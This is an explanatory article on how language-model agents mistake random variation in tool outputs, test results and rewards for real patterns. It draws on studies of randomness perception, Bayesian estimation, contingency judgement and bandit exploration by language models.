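# How Language-Model Agents Mistake Noise for Structure in Their Own Feedback

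## What does it mean for an agent to see structure in noise?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. Examples include coding assistants that edit a program and run its tests, and systems that search the web, operate business software or analyse data. The results the agent reads, such as tool outputs, error messages, test results and scores, are called environment feedback.

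Part of that feedback varies by chance. A web service times out although nothing is wrong with it. A test fails once and passes on the next run. A score rises two points because the model happened to sample better answers. Noise is variation that would have occurred even if nothing relevant had changed. An agent sees structure in noise when it infers a pattern, a cause or an improvement from results that noise alone explains. We call what it infers a spurious regularity. While a chatbot that misreads a series of coin flips gives one wrong answer, an agent that misreads noise in its feedback may drop a good tool, rewrite correct code or keep a useless change. Its next round of feedback then comes from a situation that the mistake has altered.

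### The agent loop and where chance enters it

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe the agent loop step by step. At step k, the model receives a context C_k, which contains every earlier message, and generates a response G_k, which may include reasoning, text and tool calls. The environment then returns R_k, such as a file's contents or a test run's output. The harness (the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and rules) adds G_k and R_k to the context, and step k + 1 begins. If the harness keeps the full history, a chance event in R_3 is still in the input when the model generates G_10.

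The model itself is a source of randomness. It samples each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same agent can take a different route through the same task each time. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. An agent's best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than its worst. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model pick the most likely token every time, did not remove the spread, because rounding, parallel computation and the batching of requests still vary. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that across six models and 24 multi-step tasks, two runs in which nothing went wrong left behind the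 same state only 63.3% of the time.

Tools also add noise to an agent's feedback. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts unreliable tool behaviour into five kinds: documentation that no longer matches the tool, calls that get garbled on the way, executions that time out or crash, outputs whose format shifts, and sources that contradict each other. Only some of this is noise. A timeout may disappear when the agent retries, but a renamed field won't change back, and the agent has no direct way to tell a temporary fault from a lasting one.

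Software tests pose the same problem. *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017) defines a flaky test as one that both passes and fails on the same code, so a failure may or may not indicate a new bug. Developers still can't safely ignore every failure of a flaky test, because the program itself can be the cause. Google (2016) kept no accurate count of how often its flaky tests masked real bugs.

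*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists several sources of noise in scores: ambiguous tasks, the model's sampling, slow or rate-limited services, retry and timeout rules, and approximate scoring. Scores vary less on larger test sets. If an agent answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score from a single run is √(p(1 − p)/n). The hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, has 26 questions. An agent whose true success rate there is 50% can expect to score within about 19 percentage points of that in 95% of runs. With 500 questions, the margin is about 4 points.

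The formula overstates how much a score varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks, because the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5% in one harness with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, while the formula gives 2.2. Even a standard deviation of 1.1 points is enough to hide a small improvement.

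Some feedback is random by design. In a bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses among options that each give a reward with an unknown probability, and even the best option often gives no reward.

### Two opposite errors

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, define the error as E_M − E_evid, where E_M is the strength of a relation as the model perceives it and E_evid is the strength that the evidence supports. If an agent believes that a new prompt raises the score by two points, but repeated runs would show no gain, the error is positive. The error is negative if the agent underrates a relation that the evidence supports, or perceives the reverse of it.

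When an agent sees structure in noise, it makes what statisticians call a false positive, concluding that an effect exists when it does not. The opposite error is a missed signal, where the agent dismisses a real effect as noise. An agent can avoid either error completely by always making the other. For example, if it treats every failure as bad luck, it will never blame a working tool, but it will also keep calling a broken one.

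In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated a plausible but wrong tool result as a problem in 58.8% of trials. When nothing was wrong with the tools, they still reported a problem in 26.8% of trials. Some of those reports were legitimate because the test environments produce real errors of their own, such as authentication failures, so the rate of false alarms is lower than 26.8% by an unknown amount.

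### What chance looks like

In 20 flips of a fair coin, a run of five or more identical results turns up about 46% of the time (in 480,670 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences), and a run of four or more turns up 77% of the time. So an agent that solves half its tasks, all of them equally hard, will have five straight successes or five straight failures in nearly half of its batches of twenty, even though its ability stays the same.

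Testing many changes has a similar effect. Suppose an agent makes twenty changes to its own prompt, none of which does anything, and tests each one independently at the 5% level. Each change then has a one-in-twenty chance of passing. The probability that all twenty fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so at least one passes 64% of the time. Two or more pass 26% of the time. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

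An agent that skips the test and keeps whichever version scored best will always find a winner. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, within the range Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the best score among twenty identical versions will average about 2.8 points above the true score.

### How people misread chance

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak makes its own reversal more likely, so that tails is "due" after three heads. He (2018), in *Mislearning from Censored Data*, cites evidence for it from state lotteries, laboratory experiments with money at stake and the decisions of immigration judges. When Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, asked people to imitate a fair coin, 52.68% of their flips differed from the one before, against an expected 50%, and they produced too few long runs.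 A common explanation is belief in the "law of small numbers", the expectation that even a short sequence will show the proportions of the long run. For example, people expect a coin to come out even in any handful of tosses (*Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies*). This may not be a plain error. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, suggest that people may be picking up real features of short random sequences, which are all that limited attention and memory let them experience. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) documents that language models also tend to perceive order in random series of numbers.

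Belief in the hot hand is the opposite expectation, that a streak will continue. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky found that basketball fans expected this, but the shooting records they examined showed no sign of it, and the belief became a standard example of a fallacy. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, then proved that the usual measure is biased. If you flip a fair coin three times, the share of heads among the flips that follow a head is 5/12, or 42%, when averaged over the six possible sequences that contain such a flip. A player who shoots equally well after hits and after misses is therefore doing better than chance predicts, and correcting for the bias reverses the conclusions of the 1985 study. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, found streaks in five seasons of professional free throws, but suspected that they came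 from players having better and worse periods, not from one success causing the next. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, found a hot hand in some individuals, although the average player did worse than expected after consecutive makes. According to Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, whether people expect a streak to continue or end seems to depend on what they think generates the sequence and on how firmly they believe in a base rate, meaning how often the outcome happens in general.

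### How many failures should it take to abandon a tool?

An agent needs the same two pieces of knowledge when a tool fails. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave models a choice between two interchangeable tools with recorded success rates. In one case, the better tool had succeeded in 210 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 87.5% to 87.1%. If failures are independent and the tools never change, the agent can learn nothing more from the failure and should stay with the better tool. However, a lesson that a model writes from such a failure can lead a later run to switch.

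Real tools do break, however. Suppose the main tool succeeds 87% of the time when it works, a rival succeeds 60% of the time, and there is a 1% prior chance that the main tool has broken and now fails on every call. Bayes' rule compares how well each explanation predicts the failures. A broken tool fails with certainty and a working one fails 13% of the time, so after k failures in a row the chance that the tool has broken is

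0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.13^k).

The main tool has about a 7% chance of being broken after one failure, 37% after two and 82% after three. To choose a tool, the agent multiplies the chance that the main tool still works by 87%, its success rate when working. This gives the next call an 81% chance of success after one failure, 54% after two and 16% after three. The other tool has a 60% chance throughout, so the agent should wait until the second failure to switch, when the chance that the main tool has broken exceeds the break-even point of 31%.

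In this example, both errors lower an agent's chance of success on its next call. Switching after one failure lowers it by 21 percentage points, staying after two failures by about 6, and staying after three by 44.

After two failures, the main tool is still more likely to be working than broken, by 63% to 37%. The agent should switch anyway, because the alternative is now the better choice. But if it also records that the main tool is broken, it is drawing a conclusion that the decision to switch doesn't support.

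The calculation also covers only the next call. An agent with hundreds of calls left might reasonably try the main tool a third time, since a single success would prove that the tool works and let the agent return to the 87% rate on every later call.

The result depends heavily on the 1% base rate. The table repeats the calculation for a tool that breaks less often and one that breaks more often.

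| Failures in a row | Chance broken, base rate 0.1% | Chance broken, base rate 1% | Chance broken, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 7% | 46% |
| 2 | 6% | 37% | 87% |
| 3 | 31% | 82% | 98% |

With a base rate of 10%, one failure justifies switching. With a base rate of 0.1%, the agent should not switch after two failures, and a third brings it almost exactly to the break-even point. An agent that ignores the base rate, treating "broken" and "working" as equally likely at the start, estimates an 88% chance of "broken" after one failure, when the correct estimate is 7%.

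The tool's usual reliability also matters. If it normally succeeded 99% of the time, one failure would raise the chance of a fault from 1% to 50%, because a working tool would rarely fail.

### Scatter around a rate and change in the rate

The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The 13% of calls that fail while the tool is in order are stochasticity, random scatter around a fixed rate. The possibility that the tool has broken is volatility, a change in the rate itself. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning*, study a learner that has to estimate both. They start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity through noisy observations. After each outcome the learner moves its estimate by a fraction α of the surprise, where

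α = (w + v) / (w + v + s).

Here w is the learner's existing uncertainty, v the volatility and s the stochasticity. With w = 1, v = 1 and s = 2, the learner moves its estimate halfway towards each new observation. If s rises to 8, it should move only a fifth of the way. If s stays at 2 and v rises to 7, it should move four fifths of the way. The learner should therefore give the latest result less weight relative to older ones when noise increases, and more when the underlying value changes faster.

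Volatility and stochasticity both make outcomes more surprising, so an agent cannot identify the source of a surprise from its size. The order of outcomes gives some evidence, because volatility makes neighbouring outcomes resemble each other and stochasticity weakens the resemblance. Three failures in a row suggest a fault, but three failures scattered over 25 calls are about what a healthy tool with an 87% success rate produces. A single success among those calls also rules out a tool that fails on every call.

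Piray and Daw also simulate learners that can represent only volatility or only stochasticity. A learner that cannot represent stochasticity attributes random scatter to change. An agent makes the same mistake when it declares a service dead after one timeout. A learner that cannot represent volatility attributes real change to noise, much as an agent does when it keeps retrying an endpoint that no longer exists.

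Volatility is common enough in practice that an agent cannot assume its environment is stable. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audits Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and describes how such test environments drift after release as the outside software they depend on changes. Volatility also affects how researchers should score agents. In half of Nakayashiki's test cases, the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, and he counts a switch to the worse tool as a clear error only in those cases. In the other half, a recent failure could have signaled a current fault, so he calls the switch a deviation from the benchmark.

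The distinction also affects what an agent should try next. Many standard methods for bandit tasks explore an option more when its value is more uncertain, whatever the reason. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) proves that this is partly wrong when rewards are scattered around a drifting value. Volatility makes it more useful to sample an option again, but stochasticity makes it less useful, because a noisier observation carries less information. In his simulations, agents that could not represent stochasticity explored most when their observations were least informative, and agents that could not represent volatility explored too little when the environment was changing fastest.

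## Can language models recognise randomness when they see it?

The answer depends on the task, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Researchers have tested four abilities: judging whether a sequence is random, producing a random sequence, estimating a probability from a sample, and judging whether two events are related. An agent judges a sequence when it looks back over a run of failures, estimates a probability when it assesses a tool's reliability, and judges whether two events are related when it checks whether its last edit raised the score. It has to produce randomness less often, for instance when it explores options at random.

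### Finding the rule in five numbers

*The Idola Tribus of AI*, by Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), tests the first ability most directly. It uses 724 integer series. Of these, 262 followed an exact rule: 81 were arithmetic, 81 were geometric, and 100 had differences that grew by a constant step. Another 262 followed the same kinds of rule, but with one term off by 1. The last 200 had no exact rule. Half were random integers from 1 to 99, and half were random but always increasing.

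Ishikawa and colleagues gave each of five models five terms of a series and the instruction "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence". OpenAI's o3, one of the five, then graded all 3,620 answers as a correct explanation of the rule that generated the series, a different explanation that still fits, an incorrect explanation, or a statement that the series is random. The researchers counted the first two verdicts as successes. They also counted the fourth when the series had no exact rule.

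All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. On the random series, success ranged from 0% for Llama 3.3 to 52% for o3 and averaged 27%. In one failed answer from the pilot, GPT-4.1 said that the series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. That rule would make the fourth number 40, not 25.

| Model | Success on random series | Share it called random | Success when the prompt allowed "random" |
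|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% |

The success rate overstates how well the models recognise randomness, because it counts a spurious rule as a success if the rule happens to fit the five random numbers. o3 called only 28 of the 100 random series random, and its other 24 successes were rules that fit. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, it answered that the terms in odd positions fall by 27 and those in even positions rise by 24. This is true, but there are only two terms in even positions, and any two numbers differ by some constant step, so the only coincidence is that 86, 59 and 32 are evenly spaced. Three random integers from 1 to 99 are evenly spaced about once in 200 tries. A model that can try hundreds of rules of this kind will often find one that fits, which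 is the multiple testing problem again.

The instruction is unfair to the models, however, because it presupposes a rule, so a model that follows it has to supply one. Ishikawa and colleagues repeated the test with an added sentence that allowed the answer "random". Four of the five models then succeeded on 83 to 97% of the random series, while Gemini did not improve. The four were not simply calling everything random, because success on the arithmetic series stayed at 100% and average success on the other exact rules rose slightly. Most of the original failures therefore seem to have come from the loaded question rather than from an inability to notice that no rule fits. Random series that always increased remained harder, with an average success rate of 56%, perhaps because the increase is a real regularity and leads the models to look for a more exact one.

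Five numbers are also too few to rule out every rule, because a polynomial of degree four or less can be fitted through any five points. Calling a series random is therefore a judgement about which rules are simple enough to count. This makes the 24 rules that o3 found partly defensible. The failures are much less defensible, since an answer was supposed to fail only if it contradicted the numbers shown.

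Using a model as the grader seems a smaller problem. In the pilot, o3's verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 17 of 21 answers. In three of the four mismatches, o3 confused the two kinds of correct answer, which doesn't change the score, and in the fourth it rejected a valid answer. But 21 answers to four series are too few for a strong check. Ishikawa and colleagues note that o3 rejected 48 of its own 100 answers on random series, and conclude that it asserts patterns it can recognise as false. We are less sure, because the grading prompt stated how the series had been generated, which o3 wasn't told when it answered.

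The series with one term off by 1 are the closest to what an agent usually reads, which is a real trend with some noise. Average success on these series was 34 to 42%. But when o3 was given 4, 13, 22, 32, 40, it answered that each term adds 9, and the researchers labelled this incorrect because the fourth term is 32 rather than 31. Someone who expected measurement error might well give the same answer, so these low scores are weak evidence about whether models see structure in noise.

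All five models date from April 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026.

### Telling chance from a rule in longer sequences

In an earlier experiment, reported in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used a more neutral question. They showed GPT-3.5 increasingly long sequences of coin flips that repeated a simple pattern, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had generated them. The model at first classified the sequences as random with high confidence, then switched sharply to classifying them as non-random with high confidence after enough repetitions.

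An ideal judge would also change its mind within a few flips, so a sharp switch is not an error in itself. Any particular sequence of n fair flips has probability 2^−n. Bigelow and colleagues set its probability under a non-random process at 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Suppose "repeat heads, tails" takes 10 bits. After 8 flips that fit this pattern, chance is the better explanation by a factor of four. Each further flip that fits doubles the odds in favour of the pattern, so after 12 flips the pattern is better by a factor of four. The experiment shows that even GPT-3.5 could detect a strong pattern, but it gives less evidence about how often a model reports a pattern in flips that have none.

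In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model read the record of a rock-paper-scissors game and had to identify both players' strategies. Some players ignored earlier moves, and most of these chose every move at random with fixed probabilities. Others followed a deterministic rule, such as a set reply to the opponent's last move.

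This is an easy problem for a conventional program. If a player chooses evenly at random, its moves agree with any given rule a third of the time, so the chance of ten agreements in a row is 1 in 59,049. A maximum-likelihood program, which picks whichever strategy makes the observed moves most probable, identified every player correctly at every record length from 100 to 1,000 rounds.

All seven language-model configurations identified the history-ignoring players less accurately as the record grew, and nearly all also got worse at identifying the rule-followers. Rule-followers were harder to identify overall, and the difference was significant for every configuration except GPT-5. Wang and colleagues scored only whether a model named the right player, so their results don't give a false positive rate. A model that misidentified a random player may have mistaken chance for a rule or confused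 two random players. The decline with length is still worrying for agents because their histories get long.

Unlike the models in these tests, an agent can usually ask for more evidence, which gives it an advantage. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on a word-based version of the Wason 2-4-6 task, where a player tries to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples and learning whether they fit. Models that proposed examples meant to disprove their own hypothesis consistently did better than models that looked for confirmation. Reasoning models were generally stronger, but none came close to optimal play.

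### Producing random sequences

Much of the coin-flip research tests whether language models can produce randomness, which they do badly. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several models to flip a coin. Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 trials at temperatures up to 1.0. People imagining a first flip also favour heads, but they choose it only about 80% of the time.

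When asked for 20 flips, the models switched between heads and tails too often. Even at higher temperatures, most averaged around five switches in every eight flips, compared with 3.5 for a fair coin. They almost never produced three heads in a row, which happens in 79% of genuine 20-flip sequences. People make a milder form of the same kind of error, which is related to the gambler's fallacy. They switch about 60% of the time in the studies Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite, versus about 71% for the models.

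Llama 3 switched between heads and tails on 65% of flips when it wrote the letters with spaces between them, but on only 38% when it wrote them without spaces. A stable belief about coins shouldn't depend on the spacing, so this is evidence against the idea that models expect random flips to alternate, as people do. Van Koevering and Kleinberg also tested whether the models were reciting memorised sequences and found that in general they were not, although Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with the same four flips.

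More recent work suggests the problem has persisted. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 15 probability distributions. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes what seems to be the same audit, in which 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution when each draw was a separate request. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that clear failures remained with the reasoning step switched off, so too much reasoning is not the cause. Without that step, Qwen3-8B returned the number 42 every time.

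We think the ability to generate randomness matters least for whether models can recognise it. A model that generates random numbers poorly can still judge randomness fairly well, as the 83 to 97% success rates on number series suggest, and an agent that needs a random number can call a function for it. *Mutual Debiasing* proposes a method that partly takes this approach. The model writes two strings of characters, and a fixed calculation turns them into a number from the desired distribution.

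### Estimating a rate from a sample

To estimate how often a tool fails, an agent has to combine what it expected beforehand with what it has seen. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried to separate errors in these two parts in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They used small open models and read each model's estimate from the probability it gave to "heads" as the next word.

Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling the base models that the coin lands on heads X% of the time made little difference, and they still put heads at roughly 60 to 80% whatever X was. Models tuned to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when X was close to 0 or 100. Showing actual flips in the prompt worked better than stating the percentage. Three flips clearly reduced the error, but 100 did not eliminate it.

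Gupta and colleagues conclude that models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their error comes from a poor prior, the estimate they start with. This explanation is plausible for short records but less so for long ones. For example, if the prior is 70% heads and counts for as much as two flips, the estimate after 100 flips with 20 heads is (1.4 + 20)/(2 + 100), or 21%, so the prior has almost no effect.

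The paper's measurements suggest a second source of error, which is that the models discount older flips. In one experiment, the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads after 50 of 100 flips. The models' estimates resembled those of a learner that multiplies its old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. The learner forgets nothing if γ is 1. With a lower γ, its counts level off at a total of 1/(1 − γ) flips, and each new flip then moves the estimate a fraction 1 − γ of the way to 0% or 100%. The best-fitting γ was 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a memory of about 11 flips, and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a memory of fewer than two.

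Forgetting is sensible when the coin changes, as it did here. But if the Llama model used the same γ on a fair coin that never changes, its estimate would have a standard deviation of √(0.25(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)), or about 30 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a learner that used all 100 flips. The model would be treating random scatter as changes in the coin. We don't know whether the models forget less when the coin is stable, because the fit comes from a coin that changed.

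The way researchers measure the model's estimate also matters. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters: the probability the model gave to heads on the next flip, as in Gupta's study, and its answer when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. Llama-3.1-8B's next-flip probability followed the rate of heads with a slope of 0.74 (1 would be perfect) when the model was shown a record of 64 flips, but with a slope of only 0.01 when it was told the rate.

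The smaller models showed the opposite pattern in their explicit answers, which followed stated rates and counts far more closely than records. For records, the slopes were between 0.02 and 0.32. Gupta's finding that models neglect a stated bias may therefore apply when they continue a sequence but not when they answer a question about it. A small model can also continue a log of successes and failures quite accurately, then report a success rate that barely reflects the log. Larger models' answers followed records more closely, with a slope of 0.97 for Qwen3.8-27B.

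*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models 100 coin flips one at a time and asked for a prediction after each. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 50%. The larger models told the coins apart better but often overshot towards 0% or 100%. This may be overconfidence, but the prompt told the models to predict the next flip, and the best single prediction for a coin with 75% heads is always heads. Some of the overshoot could therefore come from a model choosing the likelier answer, even if its estimate of the rate was correct.

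### How much is the old evidence worth?

Two estimates can be equal even though new evidence should change one more than the other. An observer who starts out considering every possible rate of heads equally likely, then sees k heads in n tosses, should put the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second to only about 51%. An agent that doesn't track how much evidence supports an estimate can't tell how much a new result should change it.

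Li and colleagues gave nine models 64 coin flips, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. They then added 16 new flips and calculated how many flips' worth of weight each model gave the original evidence. The correct weight is 64 in both cases, but the models' weights ranged from 20 to 53 with the full record and from 9 to 151 with the summary. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

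Ignoring the small effect of the prior, 16 new flips after 64 old ones should move an estimate 20% of the way towards the new rate. If the model counts the 64 old flips as only 20, the estimate moves 44% of the way, and if it counts them as only 9, the estimate moves 64%, so a short lucky streak looks like an improvement. If it counts them as 151, the estimate moves less than 10% of the way, and the model would be slow to detect that a tool had broken.

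A fairly simple remedy in this setting is to have a reasoning step write the counts into the context first. The 64 flips were then worth 58 to 67 flips in either form, but the answer followed the written count even when it was wrong.

### Judging whether two events are related

The fourth ability is the one an agent uses when it asks whether something it did had an effect. Psychologists test it in people with the contingency-judgement task. The participant reads about a series of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered, and then rates how effective the medicine is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give this example:

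| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

Of the 100 patients who took the medicine, 40 recovered, as did 40 of the 100 who did not take it. The usual measure of contingency, ΔP, is the recovery rate with the medicine minus the rate without it, here 40% − 40% = 0. The 40 patients who took the medicine and recovered are no evidence for it, because just as many recovered without it. An agent that restarts a service and sees the next call succeed has observed only a success after a restart. To learn whether restarting helps, it also needs to know how often calls succeed when it does nothing.

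Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, each with 20 to 100 patients and a ΔP of zero. They asked three models to reply with only a number from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini gave a 0 in only 20.5% of scenarios, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o-Mini in none.

The right answer may not be exactly 0. Carro and colleagues print one scenario with 32 patients. By our count of the list, 13 of the 26 treated patients and 3 of the 6 untreated patients recovered. (The summary printed with it gives 80% for both groups, but ΔP is zero either way.) With only six untreated patients, the standard error of ΔP is about 23 percentage points, so the data don't rule out a useful medicine. The scale also can't record a harmful effect, so any uncertainty raises the rating. If we average over the uncertainty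 and count harmful effects as 0, we get a rating of about 9, which is well above 0 but still far below what the models gave.

Prior knowledge could also justify a higher rating in some scenarios, such as those about paracetamol for fever, an established treatment for which a doctor would reasonably draw on more evidence than the 32 patients listed. But it can't explain the overall result, because ratings for invented medicines were no lower, and if anything slightly higher.

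We see other reasons to treat the ratings with caution. The models had to give their ratings without showing any working, and Carro and colleagues suggest that models may avoid the ends of a scale. The study has no human comparison group, and because it has no scenarios in which the medicine works, we can't tell whether stronger evidence would have raised the ratings. An earlier version, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), includes a more natural task, writing headlines for abstracts that report spurious correlations. Writing from a journalist's perspective, the three models made a causal claim in 17.5 to 35.4% of headlines, while the comparable figure for press releases written by people is 22%. The models look much less unusual on this task than on the rating scale.

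Mai and colleagues tested newer models and 100 people on each task. In one task, participants read about 18 good and 8 bad actions by members of a large group, and 9 good and 4 bad actions by members of a small one. In both groups, 69% of the actions were good. When asked to pick a teammate, people chose someone from the small group 46% of the time. The nine models did so 15% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 did so 12% of the time. In a similar task about two companies, the gap between people and models was smaller: people chose the smaller company 40% of the time, the models 31% and GPT-5.2 43%.

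Mai and colleagues interpret the preference for the larger group as an illusory association. We think the main comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. By the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), the next action is good with probability 67.9% for the large group and 66.7% for the small one, so a participant who has to choose and always picks the better option would always choose the large group. A control condition is more convincing, because the large group had 16 good and 8 bad actions, which lowers its probability to 65.4%, slightly below the small group's. Four models did this task and the matching company task, and in seven of the eight cases they still chose the larger side significantly more than half the time. However, the difference they missed was small, and they mostly chose the better group when the two groups were the same size and the difference was larger.

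Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between models and people, from 31 to 20 percentage points for the groups and from 9 to 6 for the companies.

The third task is perhaps the most relevant to agents, because it concerns events that follow one another. Participants read two ambiguous stories, one of them about a surge of emails before a promotion decision, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the events were to be connected, with 4 meaning uncertain. People averaged 4.3 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.2. GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.6 when the researchers reordered the events so that the sequence was evidence against a connection, and rose to 7.0 when there was direct evidence of one. The model therefore responds to evidence, but when the evidence was only suggestive, its rating was much closer to 7.0 than to 4.

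## How do agents behave when rewards are partly random?

In the tests described so far, models judged or continued data that someone else had collected. An agent in a bandit task usually sees only the reward of the option it chose, so its choices determine what data it collects. An unlucky start can therefore do lasting damage, because an agent that drops an option stops receiving the evidence that would correct its low estimate.

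### Why a bad start can last

Suppose option A gives a reward 60% of the time and option B 50%, and the agent knows neither figure. It tries each option twice and from then on always chooses the one with the higher average. If A gives no reward on either try and B gives one, A's average is 0% and B's is 50%. B's average will go up and down, but after one reward it can never fall to 0%, so the agent never tries A again and A's average stays at 0%.

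The chance that A loses both draws while B wins at least one is 0.4² × 0.75, or 12%. When this happens, the agent sticks with B and gives up a tenth of a reward per round on average. If it stores its opinion of A as a lesson, the loss can carry over to later tasks. The agent correctly records that A lost twice, but it wrongly treats two draws as enough to establish A's rate.

Standard bandit algorithms avoid this by giving an option extra credit when they have little data on it. One of them, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), chooses the option with the highest value of

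average + c√(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of draws so far, n is the number from that option, and c sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose c is 1 and B has now won four of eight draws, while A still has its two losses. A's score is √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, and B's is 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 8), or 1.04. The algorithm therefore goes back to A after only ten draws.

### Running totals and early commitment

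*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) tested whether language models explore in this way without help. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that models often default to short-sighted choices, although some prompts got better results from GPT-4. Models also did better when the prompt gave the number of draws and the average reward for each option than when it gave a raw list of choices and rewards. If the reward rates never change, this summary contains everything in the list that is relevant to the choice, and the model doesn't have to count.

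Totals do not solve the problem, however. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent pass arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Each prompt listed how many questions the agent had sent to each peer and the peer's success rate, with a warning that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small open model), GPT-4 and GPT-5, with 30 runs of 50 rounds each.

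With all three models, the agent sent nearly all 50 questions to A in some runs and nearly all to B in others. UCB sent more questions to A in most runs. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, but it also often settled on one peer early and stayed with it.

The agents stopped comparing peers early, which is better evidence of a problem than their ending up with the worse peer. An agent could compare the peers carefully and still choose the worse one, because 50 rounds are too few to tell these peers apart reliably. If an agent asked each peer 25 questions, the difference between their observed success rates would have a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is more than the true difference of 10. The agent would rank the peers wrongly about a quarter of the time.

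Choi and colleagues also varied A's success rate. Qwen often sent nearly all its questions to A even when A was right only 10% of the time. They interpret this as an overreaction to noisy early outcomes, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the prompt would soon have shown a success rate near 10%. An agent that started with A and never tried B would produce the same result without misreading any noise.

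In a follow-up where the peers succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, Qwen favoured the worse peer in the last ten rounds of 50% of runs. An agent that picked a peer at random at the start and never switched would do equally badly. The share of runs in which Qwen favoured the worse peer fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores.

### Settling on one of two equal options

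Agents also commit to one option when neither is better. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets that each gave a reward 25% of the time. They ran each model 200 times at each of four sampling settings, with 100 trials per run. At temperature zero, the model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. The models almost always began with planet X and switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. Raising the temperature made choices more varied but did not change the overall pattern.

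Staying with one planet didn't lower the expected reward here, so an agent that knew the planets were equal would have no reason to switch. The experiment therefore can't show that the models believed their planet was better.

Wang, Ward and Zhang explain the behaviour with a learning model. After each reward r, the value V of the chosen planet moves by A(r − V), where A is the learning rate. The probability of choosing planet X is then

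1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V_X − V_Y))),

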